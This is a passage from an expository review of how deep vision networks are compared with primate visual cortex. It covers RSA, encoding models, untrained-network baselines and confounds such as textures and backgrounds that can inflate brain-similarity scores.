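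None of the computer models that Kriegeskorte and colleagues tried, which included raw pixels, silhouettes and a model of V1, produced the category clusters. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, repeated the comparison with 37 model representations and 96 images. Of these, 27 came from older models, such as hand-designed image features and HMAX, a model of the ventral stream. Most of them had learned nothing from category labels, and two had learned from only 884 labelled pictures. Even when the researchers combined all 27, the match with human IT was only 0.17 (this and the figures below are Kendall's τ_A). AlexNet, with its 1.2 million labelled photographs, did better:

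| AlexNet layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human IT | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Match with monkey IT | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The match improves up to layer 7 and then falls. Storrs and colleagues found a similar drop in most of their networks. They suggest that it happens because training pushes the last layer towards one active unit and 999 inactive ones, which limits how well that layer can represent degrees of similarity.

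No layer reached the noise ceiling for human IT, which ran from 0.26 to 0.48. The researchers could not estimate a ceiling for monkey IT because they had data from only two monkeys. Category divisions accounted for about 40% of the variance in the human IT matrix and significantly less in every layer of AlexNet.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then trained three linear classifiers on the network's layer 7, using 884 separate pictures, to tell animate from inanimate, face from non-face and body from non-body. They call this remixing because each classifier is a new weighted sum of existing units. They then reweighted the features by giving each layer and each classifier a weight, choosing the weights that best reproduced the human IT matrix, and testing the result on held-out images. The match rose to 0.38 for human IT and 0.40 for monkey IT, well inside the human ceiling. The same treatment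 did not improve the older models, which scored 0.13.

The result shows that AlexNet contained the features needed for an IT-like geometry and that the older models did not. However, AlexNet did not combine those features in IT's proportions by itself. The researchers used brain data to do that, and they added three classifiers for divisions they already knew IT emphasises. It is therefore misleading to say that AlexNet fully explains IT, as people sometimes do when summarising this result.

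Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) thought that earlier image sets were too small and too easy. For *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, they generated 1,960 images from seven categories of seven objects, showing each object in 40 random views against unrelated backgrounds. They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques and compared the results with three deep networks, including AlexNet, and three older models.

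Cadieu and colleagues mainly measured how accurately a rule of a given complexity could predict an object's category from the activity. To make the comparison fair, they reduced each network to as many units as they had recording sites and added noise to match the recordings. The deep networks did as well as IT, while HMAX and models of V1 and V2 did much worse. The models that did well on this measure also had geometries more like IT's. That association is weaker evidence than it may seem, because there were only six models and a large gap between the new ones and the old. Cadieu and colleagues concluded that performance alone could no longer rule out a shared mechanism, but left open whether there was one.

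### Architecture or training?

Every convolutional network filters and pools small patches of an image, even if its weights are random. Pictures with similar shapes therefore tend to produce similar patterns of activity in the network before any training, as they do in visual cortex. This raises the question of how much of the match between network and brain comes from the network's design alone.

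Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, built several versions of one eight-layer network. The main version learned to name 683 categories of object. Another kept its random starting weights, and a third learned to classify scenes. A fourth trained on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and a fifth trained on images of noise. Fifteen people viewed 118 photographs during fMRI and during magnetoencephalography (MEG). MEG measures the magnetic fields of neural activity every millisecond but locates them poorly.

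The untrained network's geometry correlated significantly with the brain's. It matched V1 better than the trained network did, but matched IT worse. In the MEG data, its match became significantly worse than the trained network's only from about 166 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is later than the first object-related activity in IT. Architecture without training therefore accounts for a surprising amount of the similarity.

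In the object-trained network, later layers tended to match later brain activity, with a correlation of 0.35 between a layer's position and the time at which its match peaked. This trend came entirely from the last four layers, as the first four showed a weak trend in the opposite direction. The overall correlation was −0.6 in the untrained network and about zero in the networks trained on random labels or noise. So adjusting the weights is not enough to produce this order. The labels have to correspond to real categories, though not necessarily categories of object, since the correlation was 0.44 in the scene-trained network.

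A similarity score above zero is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything. The gain over an untrained network of the same design is better evidence, but many prominent comparisons do not report it.

### Nine networks, before and after fitting

Storrs and colleagues measured how much training improved the match to human IT in nine networks, from AlexNet with eight layers to one with 201. They compared each trained network with a version whose weights were random, using fMRI data from 24 people viewing 62 images of faces, objects and places. Even by a lenient statistical test, only five of the nine networks had any layer that matched human IT better when trained than when untrained. Every layer of every trained network fell short of the noise ceiling.

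They then fitted the networks to the brain data in two stages. First, for each layer, they found the 100 dimensions along which its activity varied most across a separate set of natural photographs, and weighted those dimensions to reproduce the IT matrix. Then they weighted the layers. They tested the result only on people and images not used in the fitting, so a good match could not come from overfitting alone.

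Networks that were neither trained nor fitted explained an average of 12% of the explainable variance in IT. (For these averages, even the "unfitted" networks had weights for whole layers.) Either training or fitting alone raised this to about 20%, and doing both raised it to 48%. Three of the nine networks were then statistically indistinguishable from the lower bound of the ceiling. Storrs and colleagues infer that training gives networks many of the right features in the wrong proportions. This fits the 2014 result for AlexNet.

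After fitting, the nine networks matched IT about equally well. Deeper networks did no better than shallow ones. Cadieu and colleagues had seen an association between how accurately a model named objects and how well it matched IT when they compared old models with new ones, but there was no significant association among these newer networks.

Storrs and colleagues also fitted the same nine networks to V1, whose geometry is very different from that of IT, and all nine matched it well. If one network can match both regions, depending on the weights chosen in fitting, then a good match after fitting is evidence of what we can extract from the network, but much weaker evidence of how the network organises its own activity. The unfitted scores are a better guide to that organisation, and they were modest.

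### Artificial objects

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, suspected that the earlier fMRI studies had been too noisy to reveal a mismatch. They ran three experiments, each with six to ten participants, who saw blocks of ten pictures from one category, such as cars, elephants or scissors. Averaging over a block gives a more reliable response, and the noise ceilings were much higher than in 2014. They compared 14 networks with the brain without fitting the networks to the brain data.

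For real objects, several networks, including AlexNet, fully captured the geometry of the early visual areas. None did so in the higher areas that correspond roughly to monkey IT, where the best network captured about 60% of the explainable variance. Both brain and network separated animate from inanimate things, but the higher visual areas put faces far from bodies, whereas the later layers of the networks put them side by side. This difference might arise because networks rarely encounter a head without a body in training, though Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam reply that people rarely see one either.

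The study also included nine families of computer-generated shapes that don't resemble any familiar object. For these shapes, no network fully captured the geometry of even the early visual areas, and all but one failed in the higher areas. The higher areas seemed to group the shapes by both overall form and local details, while the networks seemed to group them mainly by local details. Training one network on pictures with scrambled textures, which makes networks rely more on shape when classifying objects, did not make its geometry more like the brain's.

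The study had only six participants and eight categories, which form just 28 pairs. "Fully captured" here means that the researchers found no significant shortfall, and a small sample makes shortfalls harder to find. The shortfalls they did find are therefore more convincing than the results described as "fully captured".

This 60% and the 48% from Storrs and colleagues are also not on the same scale. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam divide a network's correlation by the lower bound of the ceiling and square the result. Storrs and colleagues square the correlation and divide it by the average of the two squared bounds. For a correlation of 0.24 and a ceiling that runs from 0.26 to 0.48, the first method gives 85% of the explainable variance and the second gives 39%. A claim that a network explains "most" of the explainable variance in IT can therefore depend on the choice of method alone.

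### Eight categories instead of a thousand

The main networks discussed so far all learned to tell hundreds of categories apart, which might explain why they resemble IT. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested this explanation by training hundreds of networks on far easier tasks, with between two and 64 categories.

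To make the categories, the researchers took an already trained network and found the dimension along which its responses to photographs varied most. They split the photographs in half along that dimension. Splitting them again along a second dimension made four categories, and a third made eight. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels. Within each design, everything except the labels stayed the same, including the photographs.

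The tests used fMRI data from eight people who viewed 907 photographs, and recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that viewed 5,000. For each network, Mehta and Bonner chose the best-matching layer on one set of images and reported its score on another, so that the selection would not inflate the score. Networks trained on as few as eight categories matched human and macaque high-level visual cortex at least as well as networks trained on 1,000. In the human data, this also held for two newer convolutional designs and a vision transformer. When Mehta and Bonner used linear prediction of brain responses instead of RSA, networks trained on eight categories did almost as well as those trained on 1,000, and networks trained on 32 did equally well.

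They also compared the networks with human judgements of similarity, based on 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The eight-category network matched these judgements clearly better than the 1,000-category one. It also scored higher than every ready-made model they tried, including some trained on far more data, but they did not test those differences for significance.

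The labels came from networks that had already learned a great deal, so even a three-way split could carry some of that knowledge. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight categories by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The resulting network matched human visual cortex as well as the 1,000-category one did. But when they divided the photographs by raw pixel values instead, the trained networks matched high-level cortex worse than an untrained network did. When they took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, the trained networks matched human cortex better than the 1,000-category network only once there were 57 categories.

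This makes a match with IT weaker evidence that a network represents particular kinds of object. The match seems to depend heavily on a few broad divisions, which were also the most visible in the 2008 monkey and human data. The middle layers of an eight-category network may well carry some information about dogs, but the network has no output for "dog", and its training did not reward it for telling dogs from cats that shared their label. If it matches IT as well as AlexNet does, the match cannot be what makes AlexNet's activity about dogs rather than animals or natural things in general.

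## Predicting neural responses from network activity

RSA compares a layer's overall geometry with the brain's, without reweighting its units. A more direct test is to predict a single neuron's response to a picture from the network's activation pattern for the same picture. Researchers call the prediction rule an encoding model. It is nearly always a weighted sum of the activations of the network's units, with separate weights for each neuron or voxel.

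### Fitting and testing the weights

Suppose an electrode records from one neuron in a monkey's IT while the monkey views 3,000 photographs. Researchers run the same photographs through AlexNet and pair the activation pattern x of a chosen layer with the neuron's response y for each photograph. They set aside 600 photographs for testing and use the other 2,400 to find weights w, one per unit, that bring the weighted sum w·x as close as possible to y.

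AlexNet's second-to-last layer has 4,096 units, so there are more weights than training photographs. Some choice of weights will usually reproduce all 2,400 responses exactly, random noise included, and then do badly on new photographs. Ridge regression guards against this by penalising large weights. After subtracting the averages from x and y, it finds the w that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²,

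where i runs over the training images and j over the units. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X is the table of activation patterns, with one row per image, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ sets the price of large weights. As it grows, all the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction moves towards the neuron's average response. To choose λ, researchers hide some of the training images, fit the weights on the rest, and keep the value that best predicts the hidden ones.

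They then use the fitted weights to predict the responses to the 600 test photographs. The score is either the correlation between predicted and actual responses or the share of the variance that the predictions account for. They often correct this score for the noise ceiling.

An encoding model is much more flexible than RSA, as a layer with two units shows. Unit 1 follows the brightness of the picture, and unit 2 is on for animals:

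| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| car | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The rule "5 plus 15 times unit 2" predicts the neuron perfectly. But if the whole brain region consists of neurons like this one, RSA gives the layer a Spearman correlation of exactly 0. Brightness dominates the distances in the layer, so the cat is ten times as far from the dog as from the car, whereas the brain region responds identically to the cat and the dog. The encoding model can ignore brightness by giving unit 1 a weight of zero, but plain RSA cannot reweight the units.

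Ridge regression reduces this freedom a little. Unit 2 varies so little that it needs a large weight, and with λ = 1 the penalty cuts that weight from 15 to 7.5. Even so, a high encoding score, like a match in fitted RSA, mainly shows what we can extract from a layer.

### The 2014 result

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, made encoding models a standard way of comparing networks with the ventral stream. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as boats, faces and tables, in varied positions against unrelated backgrounds.

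Yamins and his co-authors began by searching almost 6,000 small convolutional networks, which had one to three layers and random filter weights, and differed in features such as thresholds and pooling. For each network, they measured how well a linear classifier could sort objects using its output, and how well the same output predicted neural responses in IT. Networks that were better for sorting objects also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks picked at random, and 0.78 when the search favoured accurate networks. The most accurate networks predicted IT responses as well as networks selected for that purpose, even though the researchers had used no neural data to choose the accurate ones.

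Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network, choosing its design by how well it performed on images of entirely different objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice that of the best older model. The layer below best matched V4, where it predicted 51.7%, compared with 34.1% for a model of V2. They used neural data only to fit the final weighted sums.

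Yamins and colleagues tested whether category information alone could predict IT responses as well as the network did, using a hypothetical model that was given each image's category and nothing else. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network, and it predicted almost nothing in V4. Much of what the network shares with IT is therefore not category information. This makes the match more impressive as modelling but harder to interpret as evidence that the shared activity is about boats or faces, since much of that activity varies among pictures of the same kind of thing.

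### Many networks, similar scores

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the ventral stream. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* applies Brain-Score's regression method to recordings from macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT. The method fits each neuron's response using activity in a network's layers, then tests the fit on separate images. Networks trained on strongly blurred pictures predicted responses in V1 and V2 better than standard networks did, but differed little from them in V4 and IT.

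The early rankings suggested that networks become more like the brain as they get better at recognising objects. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) note in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that this trend levels off among the most accurate networks. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues made a large comparison of networks with human visual cortex. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, writing that vastly different architectures can reach similar scores and that the most consistent influence is the variety of images in a network's training.

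If a convolutional network and a transformer predict a brain region's responses equally well, their scores give no reason to think that the brain works more like one than the other. We might still learn something from what the successful networks have in common. Storrs and colleagues also found that different networks performed roughly equally well, using fitted RSA. They suggest that the architectural features the networks share matter most, namely many layers of filters that each cover a small part of the image.

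Conwell and Michael Bonner looked for a more specific common factor by calculating 21 measures of geometry for each of over 1,200 networks, and reported the results in a talk in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session. A signal-to-noise ratio best predicted how well a network matched human visual cortex. This ratio is roughly the distance between the clouds of activity for different categories compared with the spread within each cloud. It was a better predictor than the network's recognition accuracy. Conwell and Bonner take the result as support for the idea that the ventral stream supplies a set of features for recognising objects, and that recognition happens elsewhere. On that view, we could not tell what IT's activity is for without studying the areas that use it.

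### Networks with random weights

As with RSA, untrained networks show how much of an encoding score comes from training. *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience* (Farahat, 2025) compared trained and untrained versions of VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. The data came from 166 neurons in macaque V1, 168 sites in macaque IT and fMRI scans of eight people. For both versions, the study fitted only the final weighted sums to the brain data.

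Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual responses by only 0.009 in macaque V1, compared with 0.132 in IT and 0.138 and 0.176 in two higher areas of the human ventral stream. Farahat also found that predictions for IT improved fairly steadily during training, while those for V1 got worse after the first pass through the photographs and recovered only near the end.

Experiments on smaller networks helped to show why random weights predict V1 responses so well. Farahat varied the pooling and the threshold step, then compared filters learned from the neural data with random ones. In V1, random filters predicted almost as well as learned ones with the threshold that AlexNet uses, but did much worse with smoother alternatives and average pooling. Thresholds and pooling let even an untrained network compute complicated functions of the image, and that seems to be most of what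 is needed to predict V1 responses well. In IT, random networks predicted much less well than trained ones even when their functions were about equally complicated, so the particular weights matter there.

Some untrained networks may do better in higher areas. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes an experiment in which Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Bonner gave untrained networks vastly more random features in their last layer. The convolutional networks aligned surprisingly well with visual cortex, in tests that included macaque IT. This may be compatible with Farahat's finding. Adding random features raises the chance that some weighted sum of them behaves like a given neuron. The fitting procedure will find that sum, so the match is partly due to the fitting.

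### Another brain as the standard

If even random networks can score well, we need a standard for what counts as a high score. Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called the "NeuroAI Turing Test". Researchers use one person's brain activity to predict another's, with the same method they use for the network. The network passes if it resembles a brain as closely as brains resemble each other.

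Höfling and colleagues applied this test to 47 image and video models, using fMRI data from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. For each of 19 visual regions, they fitted ridge regressions on 1,000 of the videos and tested them on another 102. In almost every region, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's responses did. The leading models had little in common. They included a convolutional network trained to match images with captions, a model trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene, and V-JEPA 2, which learns from videos without labels.

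A model that predicts your brain responses better than my brain does has an unfair advantage, because a scan of my brain is noisy and a network's activity isn't. When Höfling and her co-authors averaged the other nine people's scans before making the prediction, much of the noise cancelled out and the brain-to-brain standard rose substantially. They suggest that this higher standard may be a more meaningful target. With RSA, the models did not show the same signs of having reached the brain-to-brain level, so the result depends on the measure as well as the standard.

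Höfling and colleagues also devised a stricter test. V1 resembles V2 closely and later areas less, so a good model of V1 should show the same pattern of similarity. They compared each model layer with all the regions, not just its target region, and correlated its scores with those of the target region in other people's brains.

Suppose one person's V1 scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 when compared with another person's V1, V2, V4 and a later region. A network layer that scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 against the same regions has almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.99. A layer that scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 matches V1 equally well, but its pattern has a correlation of only 0.22 with that of the first person's V1. This layer matches all four regions fairly well, which suggests that it is a general-purpose source of visual features rather than a model of V1 in particular.

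The patterns were very consistent from person to person, and every model fell short of that consistency. The researchers relied mainly on RSA here because the regression scores had reached their limit. The V-JEPA models, which had the best overall scores, did poorly in most regions. To check that the patterns reflect something real about the brain, the researchers compared them with a map of its wiring, averaged over 1,065 people. The agreement was better than chance in six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, but in none of the later ventral regions. The test is therefore better supported for early vision than for the areas most involved in recognising objects.

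### The same accuracy, different dimensions

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found a mismatch within single brain regions. They treat a region's response to an image as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement site. Only some directions in this space carry a signal that repeats when the person sees the image again. The researchers found these directions by splitting the repeated scans into two halves and using each half to predict the other. By their weighting, three directions accounted for an average of 88.6% of the reproducible signal.

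The predictions from a network also vary along certain directions, and the question is whether these are the same ones. If u is a reproducible direction of length one, and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span the network's predictions, then the share of u that the network recovers is

‖Qᵀu‖².

This is 1 if the predictions include the whole of u, 0 if they are perpendicular to u, and one half if they lie along a single line at 45 degrees to u.

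Nakamura and colleagues tested three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, each with trained and with random weights, on neural data from eight people who had viewed 515 photographs. In 29 comparisons, the trained and untrained versions of a network predicted a brain region's responses with accuracies no more than 0.01 apart. But in 23 of the 29, the two versions differed in how much of the reproducible signal they recovered, and this difference was larger than that between 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains. The trained version recovered more in 21 cases.

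This changes how we should read Farahat's result for V1, because training may alter a network's match to early visual cortex in ways that an average over neurons or voxels hides. Nakamura and colleagues studied only V1 to V4, so their analysis does not show whether the same happens in the human counterpart of IT. They also warn that recovering the right directions does not make a whole network brain-like, because the result depends on the region, the images and the fitted weights.

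### Comparing decisions image by image

The methods so far count every reproducible difference between responses, whether or not it helps to tell objects apart. Qian and colleagues wanted to compare only the differences that matter for a decision. For pictures of cars and planes, for example, they find the weighted sum of a monkey's neural responses that best separates the two categories, and do the same with a network's units. Each picture then has a score in each system, which shows how strongly the activity favours "car" over "plane". The decision variable correlation measures whether the cars with the most car-like scores in one system also have them in the other. The researchers calculate it separately for the cars and the planes, so two systems do not get a high correlation just by telling the categories apart.

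Noise lowers the measured correlation between two systems. To correct for this, researchers split each system's neurons or units into halves and compare the halves. If a monkey's halves correlate at 0.4, a network's at 0.9, and halves from different systems at 0.3, the corrected correlation is 0.3 / √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The data came from V4 and IT in two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images from eight categories. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, while the correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged only 0.29. More accurate networks tended to be less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). Networks trained on much larger collections of images averaged 0.24, and those trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images averaged 0.27.

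This is nearly the opposite of the early Brain-Score trend. Both findings can be true, because a network may contain everything needed to predict a neuron's responses and still differ from the monkey in which cars are hard to recognise. However, the recordings came from only two monkeys, with 100 neurons in each.

The "decisions" are also hypothetical, because the monkeys looked at pictures without doing any task, and Qian and his co-authors worked out what an ideal reader of the neurons would have decided. Studies of actual choices also have problems. Several compared the errors of people and networks using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, and found very little agreement. Qian and colleagues point out that kappa is necessarily low when one side is much more accurate. If a person is right 75% of the time and a network 25%, kappa cannot exceed 0.2, even if both find the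 same images difficult.

### From prediction to use

A successful encoding model shows that a layer contains enough information to reconstruct the measured signal. This is only indirectly relevant to the first item of the checklist. If an IT neuron is known to respond to fur, a layer that predicts its responses well on varied images probably carries information about fur. But predicting a neuron's responses doesn't show what the neuron responds to.

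As with a probe, the experimenter supplies the weights, so a good prediction doesn't show that the network uses the information. In the two-unit layer above, the next layer might take input only from unit 1, even though unit 2 predicts the neuron perfectly. The monkey might not use the neuron either.

Encoding models also predict in only one direction, from network units to neural responses. A network can contain thousands of units unlike anything in the brain and still predict neural responses almost as well, because the fit can give those units weights near zero. In another talk at the Vision Sciences Society meeting, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar compared prediction in both directions. They recorded from 288 sites in IT while two macaques performed object discrimination tasks, and collected judgements on the same sort of task from 80 people. In AlexNet and three other networks, prediction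 was more accurate in one direction than in the other. The tenth of units that matched IT best also predicted the choices of both monkeys and people better than the tenth that matched it worst.

This connects the match to the animals' behaviour, which an ordinary encoding score leaves out. These units may share with IT the information that guides the monkey's choice, or the units, the neurons and the choices may all vary with how hard an object is to make out. These two explanations cannot be distinguished from recordings alone.

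## What a high similarity score leaves undetermined

A network might score highly against a brain region because the two work alike, or for reasons that have little to do with how either recognises objects. To find out which, researchers compare systems whose workings they already know, or change the images and see how the score changes. With both approaches, they have found systems that differ greatly but score as if they were nearly identical.

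### Rotating the four-image example

If we plot the four activation patterns used earlier to explain RSA as points and rotate them all by 45 degrees around the origin, we get the activity of another possible two-unit layer. Its units, u and v, have the activations

u = (x₁ − x₂) / √2 and v = (x₁ + x₂) / √2,

where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of the original units.

| Picture | Original unit 1 | Original unit 2 | New unit u | New unit v |
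|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 1 | 2.12 | 3.54 |
| dog | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| car | 1 | 4 | −2.12 | 3.54 |
| chair | 1 | 3 | −1.41 | 2.83 |

A rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so both layers have the same dissimilarity matrix and the same Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the cortex. (AlexNet's thresholded units can't be negative, but adding 3 to every value of u would fix this without changing any distance.)

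The units themselves are quite different. In the original layer, unit 1 is more active for both animals than for both artefacts, and unit 2 does the opposite. In the rotated layer, u separates the animals from the artefacts, while v carries no information about that division because it has one value for the cat and car and another for the dog and chair. Silencing u would erase the division, but silencing either original unit would not.

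A neuron's tuning is the way its activity depends on the stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show that the tuning and noise of all the neurons in a population together determine the geometry, but that many different sets of tuning produce the same geometry. The geometry therefore can't show whether a few specialised neurons carry a distinction or many neurons share it. But it determines how well an ideal reader of the whole population could tell the images apart, as long as the noise is equally strong in every direction. For example, any weighted sum of the original units equals some other weighted sum of u and v.

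How much this matters depends on whether we take the vehicle of representation to be the whole activation pattern or the single unit. The two layers could represent the same things in the same way only if the vehicle is the whole pattern, since v is unlike either original unit. Rotation is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that a network and a brain share a mechanism than for the claim that their activity is about the same things.

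### Features that go together

Things that are alike in one way are often alike in others. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and similar in shape, and a dog differs from a light bulb in both respects. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, use examples like this to explain how a system that registers only shininess could have almost the same geometry as one that registers only shape. They call this the mimic effect, and they trained networks to test how large it could be.

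They trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary photographs from ten categories, and other copies on the same photographs with one pixel altered, in a position that depended on the category. These other copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel, labelling photographs perfectly with it and at close to chance without it. In one version, the distances between the pixel positions followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. The RSA score between that pixel network and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. When the positions followed no such pattern, the score was much lower.

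Dujmović and colleagues found the same result with monkey data. They took pictures that other researchers had shown to macaques and added a small patch to each, positioned to follow the geometry of the monkeys' IT responses. A network that could recognise only the patch matched IT as well as one trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures.

This result is open to objection because the experimenters copied the brain's geometry into the patches, and the monkeys had seen the pictures without any patches. A further experiment addresses part of this objection by positioning the pixels without brain data. The researchers took pictures from the 2008 comparison of humans and monkeys and placed the pixels by category, with inanimate things near the top, animate things near the bottom, humans on one side and animals on the other. The resulting network matched human IT as well as one trained on ordinary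 photographs. Placing the pixels at random made the match significantly worse.

Any feature that varies less within these broad groups than between them could therefore produce a match, and photographs contain many such features. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as in shape. Dujmović and colleagues claim only that a high RSA score does not rule out such a confound, not that they have found one in any published result.

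The pixel's position carries information about an object's category, so the pixel networks' activity does too. But the networks could no longer tell the categories apart once the pixel was gone, so they would fail the control Pohl and colleagues recommend, which is to hold other features constant. Comparing a network with IT on a fixed set of photographs does not include this control.

A score that depends heavily on the test images is one warning sign. The patch networks scored poorly against IT on pictures without patches, and Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found larger mismatches for artificial shapes than for familiar objects. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence the modulation effect. In a simple simulation, they gave two systems different mathematical rules for processing the same inputs. The systems' geometries correlated strongly for a sample of birds and bicycles but weakly for one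 of dogs and aeroplanes.

### Backgrounds and textures

Encoding models have the same weakness. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined one of the IT datasets in Brain-Score, in which macaques saw objects against unrelated backgrounds. They fitted the usual regression, then tested it on 168 pairs of images showing the same object from the same angle on different backgrounds. The network received either the picture the monkey had seen or the other picture in the pair. For the four networks they tested, changing the background reduced the variance explained by more than half.

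The dataset's designers chose the backgrounds at random so that they would not help identify the object. But IT neurons can still respond to a background, and a network can predict those responses. The drop could also occur because a new background changes the network's response to the object itself. Either way, much of the original score did not come from features that the network and the monkey both extract from the object regardless of its surroundings.

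Malhotra and Bowers suspect that texture accounts for some of what remains, since many networks classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, tested this idea using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They showed 57 people 200 photographs, along with scrambled versions that kept the local patterns but showed no visible object. They used the activity of five networks, including AlexNet, to predict the geometry of the EEG responses. Network activity for the scrambled versions predicted people's responses to the original photographs almost as well as network activity for the originals did.

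Loke and colleagues conclude that the networks' predictive power comes largely from a sensitivity to texture that they share with the human brain. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The EEG result calls for some caution because Loke and colleagues used a convolutional network to make the scrambled images. That network's measurements of local patterns determined what the images kept, so other convolutional networks were likely to respond similarly to the original and scrambled images.

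A high similarity score could also come from something other than texture. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* attributes the match with EEG mainly to separating a scene into its parts. In that study, early network layers predicted EEG responses better than the later layers that specialise in categories. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* finds that networks whose activity groups textures more as people do don't have higher Brain-Scores, so a high score does not simply measure how well a network handles texture.

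If networks and visual cortex are both sensitive to texture, the match between them is genuine. Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that category-selective areas of human visual cortex could distinguish one category from another, but could not distinguish photographs of objects from scrambled images with the same features. They found much the same in networks trained on ImageNet. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a related bias in macaque IT, using new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently.

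However, people notice the scrambling at once, so human perception must depend on something that this activity leaves out or that later areas extract from it. cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on altered pictures from 48 everyday categories. The networks did consistently worse when only the overall outline could identify the object. When the researchers filled the outlines of cats and butterflies with small crosses, people still named the animals easily, while many networks classified them as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". A network could therefore match activity in IT quite well and still lack much of what people use to recognise a cat.

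### Two measures of distance

RSA scores also depend on how researchers measure distance. Suppose a layer with three units has the pattern (1, 2, 3) for a dim photograph of a dog, (2, 4, 6) for a bright photograph of the same dog, and (3, 2, 1) for a chair. The correlation distance between the two dog patterns is 0, because one is double the other, while the distance from the dim dog to the chair is 2, the largest possible value. The Euclidean distance is √14 ≈ 3.74 between the two dog patterns and √8 ≈ 2.83 between the dim dog and the chair, so by this measure the dim dog is closer to the chair than to the other dog.

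Both measures are valid, but only Euclidean distance counts a change in the overall level of activity. Doubling an activation pattern in AlexNet's second-to-last layer doubles every weighted sum in the last layer so that, ignoring the offsets, the top label stays the same but its probability rises. Correlation distance misses this change, while the Euclidean distance between the original and doubled patterns can be larger than that between the patterns for a dog and a chair. Choosing between them is harder for brain data because, as Kriegeskorte and Wei point out, nobody knows exactly how later areas use the activity.

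The choice of distance measure can change the conclusion of an experiment. In 2014, Ramírez and colleagues used fMRI to study the fusiform face area, a region of human visual cortex that responds strongly to faces. They showed people faces turned to five angles to test whether each neuron prefers a single view or responds alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right. Responding alike to mirror-image views would be a step towards recognising a face from any angle. The single-view hypothesis fitted the data better when they used correlation distance, but neither hypothesis fitted better when they used Euclidean distance.

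Comparisons of networks with IT have used both kinds of measure. For example, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used correlation distance, while Storrs and colleagues used Euclidean-type distances. Researchers could choose a measure by testing which one best predicts whether two networks make the same mistakes, but they seldom do this before comparing a network with a brain.

### Differently organised units

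Training can produce something similar to the rotated layer in the thought experiment. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. For some of the networks, they added a second training objective that rewarded similar responses from units with the same preferred digit. Units in these networks came to specialise in single digits, whereas units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits in varying degrees. Both kinds of network labelled about 98.5% of the digits correctly.

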